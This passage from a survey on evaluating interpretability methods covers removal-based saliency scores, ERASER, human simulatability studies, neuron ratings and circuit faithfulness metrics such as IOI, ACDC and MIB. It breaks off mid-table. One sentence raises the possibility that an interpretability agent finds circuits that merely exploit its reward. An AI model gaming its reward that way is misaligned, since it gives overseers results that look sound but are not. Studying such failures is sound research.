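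ROAR also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three training runs each, and used CIFAR-10 because this would have taken too much compute on ImageNet.

### Removal scores that disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested scores that don't require retraining. They applied four saliency methods and an edge detector to a CIFAR-10 network and varied the order in which pixels were removed and the colour that replaced them. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input ranked highest with the average colour as the replacement. With random colours, the highest was SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. When they removed the *least* important pixels first, so that a better method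 makes the network's output fall more slowly, the ranking roughly reversed. Gradient times input came last, and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector ignores the network, but it can do well on this test because it gives its lowest scores to flat areas of colour, and painting over those destroys little information.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree only by chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The study used a single network, so it doesn't show that removal scores are always unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues advised inventors of new methods to report several scores.

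Rong and colleagues traced much of the disagreement between removal orders to the values used to fill in removed pixels. They replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes it hard to tell which pixels were removed. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two orders rose from about zero to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining also became very similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. They called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

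The choice of filler remains a problem, however. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on an ImageNet network and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filler. They proved that this happens even for a linear model. If the filler is zero, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible score. If researchers add random noise to the pixels instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

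How much a pixel matters depends on what would replace it. Suppose a linear model has two input pixels, the first with a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1, and the second with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.8. Setting each to zero changes the output by 0.2 and 0.4 respectively, so the second matters more. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 1 and 0.25, so the first matters more. Both answers are correct because the replacement values differ.

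Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of a method's insertion score comes from images far from the training data. None of the existing fillers they tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

### Removing words

Language researchers do the same with text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER* as a shared benchmark like GLUE, a collection of language tasks that had helped drive rapid progress in language models. It combines seven existing datasets, including film reviews, reports of medical trials, and claims to check against a source. In each, people had marked the rationale, the words or sentences that support the right answer. The researchers released the labels and rationales in one format, with code, simple models to compare against and a public leaderboard. For several datasets, they also paid annotators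 to mark *all* the supporting evidence in some or all of the test examples, because the original rationales were often incomplete.

ERASER measures plausibility by how well a model's rationale overlaps with the human one. It measures faithfulness by removal. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted class for a text x, and r is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

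sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a review is negative, and its rationale is "dull and far too long". If removing those words lowers its confidence to 35%, comprehensiveness is 0.55, and a higher score is better. If the model is 85% sure when it is given only those words, sufficiency is 0.05, and a lower score is better. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

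Agreement with people and the removal scores often favoured different methods. On film reviews, the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, agreed with people better than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13). Human rationales don't necessarily do well on the removal scores, as *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out, so a method that imitates people may still score poorly on them.

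Removing words from a text raises the same objection as removing parts of an image, because a few words taken from a review don't make a normal review. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, randomly chosen words had a better sufficiency score than the words with the highest attention weights (0.49 against 0.58, where lower is better). DeYoung and colleagues didn't retrain their models, and they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

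### Toolkits

By 2022 there were so many scores that researchers began to collect them in software. One such library is Quantus, to which Hedström and colleagues added their revised randomization tests. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists the six groups of scores in Quantus. Faithfulness scores, which include ROAD, mostly use removal. Robustness scores test whether a tiny change to the input changes the map, localization scores test whether the map falls on the right object, and complexity scores measure how concise the map is. The other two groups cover randomization tests and formal properties that a method should satisfy.

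Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) also wanted to rank methods publicly. Their *OpenXAI* provides eleven scores, seven real datasets, trained models and leaderboards, all for tables of data such as loan applications. It includes a generator of artificial data, designed so that any accurate model must rely on known inputs.

Their results show how much a ranking can depend on the definition of importance. On a credit dataset with a simple logistic regression model, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients agreed perfectly with the answer key about the most important inputs. Gradient times input and SHAP agreed on only about 20%, and random guesses on 15%. But in such a model the gradient is proportional to the coefficients, so a perfect score means that the key was the coefficients. Gradient times input and SHAP also depend on each applicant's own values, as in the example with two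 pixels, and this lowered their agreement with the key.

No method was best overall. SmoothGrad did as well as any on agreement, but it was nearly as unstable as random scores on the artificial data.

### Settling disputes or choosing a score

Toolkits help researchers compute a score consistently, but not decide which score to trust. Chaszczewicz described the evaluations that followed the early saliency methods as inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. With many scores available, researchers can also emphasize the ones that suit their method.

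*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is a better test than insertion. The argument has some merit, since deletion starts from a real image and insertion from an artificial one, but it also favours the paper's own method, which leads on deletion, while RISE leads on insertion. *TimeREISE* (2022) applies both scores to time series and reports that its method leads on deletion and on the average of the two, though not on some insertion results. These cases show that researchers can choose which score to emphasise, but they don't show how often researchers abuse that choice.

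Researchers can also train a method toward a goal that resembles the metric used to score it. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, scored masks by cropping the image to the marked region, with lower (better) scores for small crops that the network still classified correctly. Among masks trained for a single goal with a fixed network, those trained to preserve the classification scored best, which the researchers attributed to the similarity between that goal and the metric. A mask that always selected the middle half of the image scored −0.09, better than most of the trained masks, which scored above zero.

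Researchers still use removal scores despite these problems. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) extended deletion and insertion to object detectors, and *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extended them to models that predict numbers. Picard and colleagues still describe deletion and insertion as the most popular faithfulness scores for saliency methods. The current version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* lists eleven papers that used ROAR to compare methods, the latest from 2025. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added a measure to Quantus that works with many of the library's existing scores.

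## Asking people whether explanations help them predict a model

Randomization and removal tests compare an explanation with the model but leave out the people who will use it. Another approach is to check whether explanations help people predict what the model will do. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. Researchers show participants some explanations, ask them to predict outputs, and compare their accuracy with that of people who saw none. Barez and colleagues call the difference explanation utility:

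utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without explanation)

If participants predict 60% of a model's outputs without explanations and 70% with them, the utility is 0.10. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

### Predictions before and after an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, but the explanation often reveals the output. LIME explanations, for example, include an estimate of it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided this problem by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. They also measured how well participants did before seeing any explanations. Participants had to answer every question, so a method couldn't score well by covering only a few easy inputs.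 The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so guessing the correct label didn't help.

One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** gives weights to the five most important words or table entries.
- **Anchor** gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model almost always produces the same output.
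- **Prototype** shows the stored example that the input most resembles. It requires a model that classifies by such resemblance.
- **Decision Boundary** shows a series of small edits that flips the output.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one.

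Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions across 39 tests. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations. The last two columns regroup the same predictions by type of test, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
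|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are significant, and at the 5% threshold we would expect about one even if no explanation helped. But the margins of error are 8 to 13 points, so several of the other methods may also help a little.

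One of the test items shows how an explanation can be accurate and still not help. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and "rich with human" with "vibrant with devoid", and the output became negative. Anchor's explanation contained only the word "bittersweet", which describes when the output stays positive but not what happens when that word is removed. After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 answers to this item were right.

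Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings without clearly improving predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. These results don't support evaluating explanations by asking people whether they like them, though they don't prove that ratings are uninformative.

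### Heat maps that help on some tasks and not others

Participants in these tests always predicted first without explanations, so practice could have raised their later scores. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided this by assigning each person to a single condition. They gathered data from 1,150 online participants and compared six saliency methods on three image tasks, with about 30 people per condition. Participants studied five images with the network's outputs, predicted its output on seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh examples. They saw saliency maps only while studying. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps computed from the image alone.

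For each of the three rounds, Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without maps. They then combined the three ratios into one score, where 1 means no benefit. For example, people predicting the output of a husky-or-wolf classifier were right 77.6% of the time in the first round with GradCAM maps and 55.7% without maps, which gives a ratio of 1.39. The ratios for the other rounds were 1.29 and 1.34, and the combined score was 1.34.

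That classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal, and a heat map makes such a mistake easy to see. Occlusion (1.22) and SmoothGrad (1.20) also helped significantly. On a task with leaves from two plant families, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped, scoring 1.11 to 1.13. None of the six methods helped on the third task, telling kit foxes from red foxes. Having a map to look at was not enough by itself, since maps that ignored the network scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks.

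The researchers then checked whether the deletion score predicted which maps were useful. It didn't, and some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. The comparison is rough, with six methods per task. The result undermines the use of deletion as evidence that a method helps people, but deletion may still measure faithfulness, since a faithful map can be hard to learn from.

Colin and colleagues suggest that no method helped people on the fox task because a heat map shows which parts of an image influence the network, but not which features of those parts it responds to. A map that marks the ears is little use if both species have similar ears and the viewer can't tell whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. Across the three tasks, maps were indeed less useful the more the marked regions of the two classes looked alike.

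*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied a different use of explanations, helping people decide whether to believe a prediction. Its 19 studies each had 50 online participants. The explanations came from GradCAM and BagNet, which produce heat maps, and from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which point to similar patches in training images. When participants saw one prediction of a bird's species with its explanation, they believed 54% to 67% of the wrong predictions, depending on the method.

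In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with an explanation but without the species names, and picked the one they thought was correct. With GradCAM, they succeeded 71% of the time when the network was right but only 26% when it was wrong, which is about chance. Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four the network had predicted. When the network was wrong, participants identified its prediction 54% of the time with GradCAM and 30% with BagNet, even though BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heat map.

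HIVE can compare very different kinds of explanation, but only after simplifying some of them. ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions in a row, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two. Colin and colleagues object that complexity is part of what a human study should measure. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that HIVE hid the activation values and sorted the patches by class, although many part-prototype models don't work that way.

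### Judging neurons at a glance

Researchers who study a model's internal parts have often asked people the simpler question of whether a neuron seems to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, used this question to test SoLU, a formula for computing activations in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. They hoped SoLU would make each neuron respond to one thing.

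Some of the article's authors rated 660 neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60.

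The obvious objection to this measure is that it counts a theme noticed by a rater as a conclusion about the neuron, when it is only an untested hypothesis. Researchers could test it by checking whether the neuron stays inactive on texts without the theme, or whether ablating the neuron makes the model worse at handling the theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already shown that annotators find themes for arbitrary mixtures of neurons about as often as for single neurons. The measure also favors simple mechanisms that people grasp quickly, which may not be the ones that matter for safety.

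Elhage and colleagues knew that quick ratings would produce both false alarms and misses, but defended them because they save time. Two earlier papers had used seven lines of evidence to establish what a handful of curve-detecting neurons do. Nobody could compare eleven models that way, whereas 660 quick ratings take 11 to 22 hours. A neuron that is easy to understand is also valuable in itself to someone who has to make sense of thousands.

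This supports using quick ratings to choose which neurons to study more closely. It gives less support for using them to compare models, because a change to a model can make its neurons look more interpretable without making them so. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect this had happened with SoLU. Their models rescaled the activations after applying SoLU, which could let unrelated features remain in the weak activations that raters never saw. In a note added later, they wrote that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric", especially when researchers optimize for it.

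### Are newer vision models easier to interpret?

In a stricter test, people have to use what they have learned about a unit. In Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a unit is usually one of the grids of activations that a layer computes from an image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Participants who guessed at random would be right about 50% of the time.

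The researchers applied this task, which Borowski and colleagues had introduced, to nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters and an architecture almost ten years old. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million parameters. Some networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit.

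With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None scored higher than GoogLeNet, though the newer networks should have if scale made networks easier to interpret. The scores were also unrelated to the networks' accuracy at classifying images, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. Synthetic images, which researchers generate to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped less than photographs for every network. With synthetic images, the more accurate networks tended to score lower.

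A score of 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, around the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it behaves otherwise.

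The researchers released their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI), with more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. About 76,000 passed all quality checks, and the rest are available for development and debugging. Each response includes the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time. The researchers hoped others would use the dataset to build an automatic measure, since testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000.

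### A program in place of the participants

Zimmermann's group built such a measure themselves. The Machine Interpretability Score, introduced by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, uses a program to solve the same task. The program relies on DreamSim, an image-similarity model that researchers had tuned to match human judgements. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of example images E. A plus sign marks images that activate the unit strongly and a minus sign those that activate it weakly. The probability that the program chooses correctly is

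p = σ(α × {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]}),

where σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α is a constant that sets how confident the program is. Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.70 to the strong examples and 0.40 to the weak ones, while the other photograph has 0.45 and 0.50. The part in braces is 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35, which is positive, so the program favours the right answer. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

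The researchers set α using 5% of the units in IMI and compared the scores with the human results. The correlation was 0.98 for averages over whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82 for single units, so there was almost no room for improvement there. The researchers also used the score to pick the units in two networks that should be easiest and hardest, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did better on the easy units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the hard units.

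Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks without human participants. They estimate that using people would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54, whereas the human study had found no relationship for photographs.

An untrained network also scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The score therefore measures how easily people can recognize what activates a unit, not whether the unit does anything the network has learned. During training, the average score peaked after one pass through the data and then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then gradually replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the score falls partly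 because the network is becoming more capable.

### Getting the answer by elimination

The two-photograph task has a flaw that may have affected these comparisons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants can succeed by working out what a unit does *not* respond to. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, the level expected from guessing, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

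In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Measured from these new starting points, ViT-B/32 gained more, about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The control covers only two networks, so it doesn't overturn the finding that scale alone failed to help. But the differences between networks were small, and a ranking based on them is unreliable without such a control for each network.

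In the replacement task, participants see what activates an SAE latent and click where they expect it to be active in a new image, with no second photograph to rule out. In a separate task, they describe the latent in words. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision models. Two were trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which learn from large image collections without class labels.

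On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, the larger label-trained model scored 86. The four foundation models, which are of similar size, scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident when describing latents from DINOv2, one of the foundation models, although it scored lowest on the clicking task and people's descriptions of its latents agreed least.

Removing the elimination shortcut made the measure depend on other tools. The "right" place to click comes from a RISE saliency map, which can't be checked against a known correct answer, though using a second saliency method gave broadly the same ranking of models. Because people judge SAE latents rather than the model itself, a poorly trained SAE could also make its model look less interpretable.

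### Why human studies stayed rare

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley et al., 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people. This is a lower bound because the search missed papers that describe a user study only in the main text. The paper also cites a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated their method with users.

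Cost is only part of the reason for this. Colin, Fel and colleagues spent about $50 to test one method on one task, and one of the HIVE studies cost $70. Testing becomes too expensive when researchers want to test every unit of a network, or repeat the test each time they adjust a method. Kim and colleagues think the greater obstacle is the time and expertise needed to design a study, and they released their code to reduce it.

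Participants' scores also vary widely, typically with a standard deviation of 20 to 30 percentage points in HIVE's four-choice task, so a study needs many people to detect a modest benefit. The studies researchers do run are often weak. Suh and colleagues found 13 that didn't report how many people took part, and many that asked little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable. Others compared the method's explanation with an obviously worse one.

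Some researchers have replaced human participants with language models, as in the benchmark *ALMANACS* (2023). But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these substitutes can predict the answer without using the explanation.

Studies with people have continued on a small scale. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested synthetic images of what activates a unit and included a group that saw no images. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) followed Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design to test the reasons language models give for their answers. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants used explanations from a bird classifier to choose a species. The study counted matches with the classifier's answer separately from correct answers, because someone who knows the bird can still fail to predict the classifier's mistake.

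## Scoring circuits, and the benchmark built to compare them

If a circuit carries out a task, the model should still perform the task when researchers disable everything outside the circuit. They can test this without human participants. The test resembles the removal tests for saliency maps, except that researchers ablate parts of the model instead of parts of the input.

### The indirect object circuit

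Much of the work on scoring circuits goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, completes sentences about two people. In one sentence, Mary and John go to the store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the paper calls the task indirect object identification (IOI).

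They measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. To find the ones that matter, Wang and colleagues used activation patching, the technique from the earlier Paris and Rome example. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head had been carrying information about which name to choose. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, working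 back towards the input.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely. Backup heads take over when the name movers stop working. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

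### Three criteria for a circuit

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. They then applied three criteria:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit should perform about as well as the whole model. Its logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56.
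- **Completeness.** The circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task. If researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, the two should still perform alike, whichever heads they choose.
- **Minimality.** The circuit should contain nothing superfluous. For each head, there should be some set of other heads such that, once they are gone, removing this one too makes a difference.

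Completeness matters because models can have redundant parts. Suppose two separate groups of heads can each find "Mary" on their own. A circuit containing only the first group is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that group from both the circuit and the model, the model can still find "Mary" using the second group, and the circuit can't.

Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%. On completeness, the circuit did well when the researchers removed random heads or whole types of head. But when they searched for the worst set to remove, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost the model's entire logit difference. High faithfulness also didn't mean that a circuit was complete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer came within 0.1 of the whole model, closer than the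 full circuit's 0.46, but removing random heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, whereas an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

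### Normalised faithfulness

Many later papers report only faithfulness, often in a form that also takes account of the "empty circuit", which is the model with every component ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. Researchers replace every component's activations with those from a sentence where "John" is the right answer, and the difference becomes −2. With only the circuit intact, it is 2.5. Faithfulness is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the drop in logit difference caused by the ablation. A value above 1 means the logit difference favors the right answer more strongly with only the circuit intact than in the full model.

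The formula becomes unreliable when the full model scores hardly better than the empty circuit, because the denominator is close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a different sample of test prompts could change the same circuit's faithfulness by about 122 percentage points.

### Hand-found circuits as an answer key

Finding the IOI circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components:

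1. Start at the output and take the connections into each component one at a time.
2. Replace what passes along the connection with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as a sentence with different names.
3. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection for good.
4. Move on to the next connection until none are left to test.

To evaluate ACDC, Conmy and colleagues treated circuits from earlier work as correct and checked whether it picked out the same connections. They varied the threshold and computed the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well an algorithm ranks connections in the circuit above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC beat two older pruning methods on three of five circuits, including IOI. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17,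 ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and people had already found all 68 by hand.

This evaluation is partly circular. Researchers had found the language-model circuits by patching activations, which ACDC automates. A high score therefore shows that the algorithm reproduces what researchers found with similar tools, including any mistakes the tools caused. If it finds a real connection that the researchers overlooked, the evaluation counts that connection as an error. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the published circuits probably included unnecessary connections and lacked important ones.

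They therefore also measured how closely each circuit matched the model's predictions, and tried the algorithms on networks whose weights they had reset. In some settings, the two older methods could partly fit even these networks, which suggests they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

Researchers still use hand-found circuits as a check. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to find circuits and counts how many published components it recovers, because people identified those components independently of the agent's reward. This guards against circuits that merely exploit the reward, but it doesn't show that the published circuits are correct. If the agent is a language model, it might also recall a well-known circuit from memory instead of finding it through experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes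 the main types of head in the IOI circuit, though it credits the work to Anthropic rather than to Wang and colleagues, who were at Redwood Research.

### How much the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated their models in the same way. They then took the IOI evaluation, which had originally given a score of 87%, and changed one detail at a time.

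| Change to the evaluation | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Replace activations with those from one other sentence, not an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every position, not just those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name the giver first | Higher |
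| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The last row concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200% for the two sentences, which average 138%.

Scores on individual sentences varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues worried that the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) partly answers this concern. It says the extreme scores on sentences where the full model's score is close to zero come from the metric, not from a serious fault in the circuit, and recommends dividing the totals. This addresses the outliers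 but not the other rows of the table.

The type of ablation matters because it changes what the circuit has to do. If researchers set activations to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name. If they replace activations with averages from sentences with the same grammar, the information that a name should come next survives the ablation, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues concluded that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation and the metric.

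The metric and the corruption method, meaning the way researchers disrupt the model's normal computation, can also affect which circuit is found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which different combinations of the two found different incomplete subsets of the IOI heads. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven analytic choices together and argues that circuit-level evidence is not robust to reasonable variation in them. It also discusses a strong objection to its own design. If several subnetworks behave identically, a change in the resulting claims may only reflect which one the method happened to pick.

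### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can avoid an unreliable answer key by using networks compiled from short programs. Tracr is a tool that compiles programs into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Two of the five circuits in the ACDC evaluation came from Tracr.

Even here, the correct circuit depended on the ablation method. One program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. A connection in its network carries each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had included such connections in the answer key, while their algorithms searched by swapping in values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues matched the key to the search, ACDC and both of the older methods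 recovered the circuits perfectly, which showed that the low scores had come from the key rather than the algorithms.

Tracr's networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and their features don't share neurons. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to build more realistic networks by training them to follow known circuits. They released 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

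Gupta and colleagues train each network to match a program by swapping intermediate results. Suppose the program first works out which name occurs twice, then outputs the other one. They run the program on one sentence but replace its intermediate result with the one from a second sentence. They make the corresponding swap in the network and penalize it if its output differs from the program's. Components with no assigned role can still influence the answer, so the researchers also swap those components' activations and penalize any change in the output. They trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time.

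The weights of these networks resemble those of ordinary trained networks more than Tracr's do. Their accuracy also changes more like an ordinary network's when researchers remove the components that ACDC leaves out of the circuit. ACDC clearly beat one of the older methods on the 16 main networks (p ≈ 0.0004). Tests on circuits that researchers had found by hand had not settled which of the two was better.

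Success on InterpBench may not carry over to real language models. Each network performs a single task and, according to Gupta and colleagues, has too few features to show how features share neurons. The IOI network has six layers with four heads each. Its circuit has three steps and lacks backup heads, which were a large part of why the original circuit was hard to identify.

### MIB's test of circuits

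By 2025, researchers had many methods for finding circuits but usually tested them on one or two tasks of their own choosing. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding the intermediate variables a model computes.

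Both tracks use four tasks: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions from the existing ARC dataset. Mueller and colleagues chose the last two because researchers had hardly studied them, so success on them would show that methods work beyond the familiar examples. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), plus a small model trained with the InterpBench method to implement a known IOI circuit. The benchmark fixes which alternative input supplies the replacement activations for each prompt. It also has a private test set and a public leaderboard.

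The circuit track scores circuit-finding methods rather than single circuits. A method ranks a model's connections, and the software builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. It then plots each circuit's normalised faithfulness against its size. The method's first score, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The second, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better.

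Here is an invented example with fewer sizes:

| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
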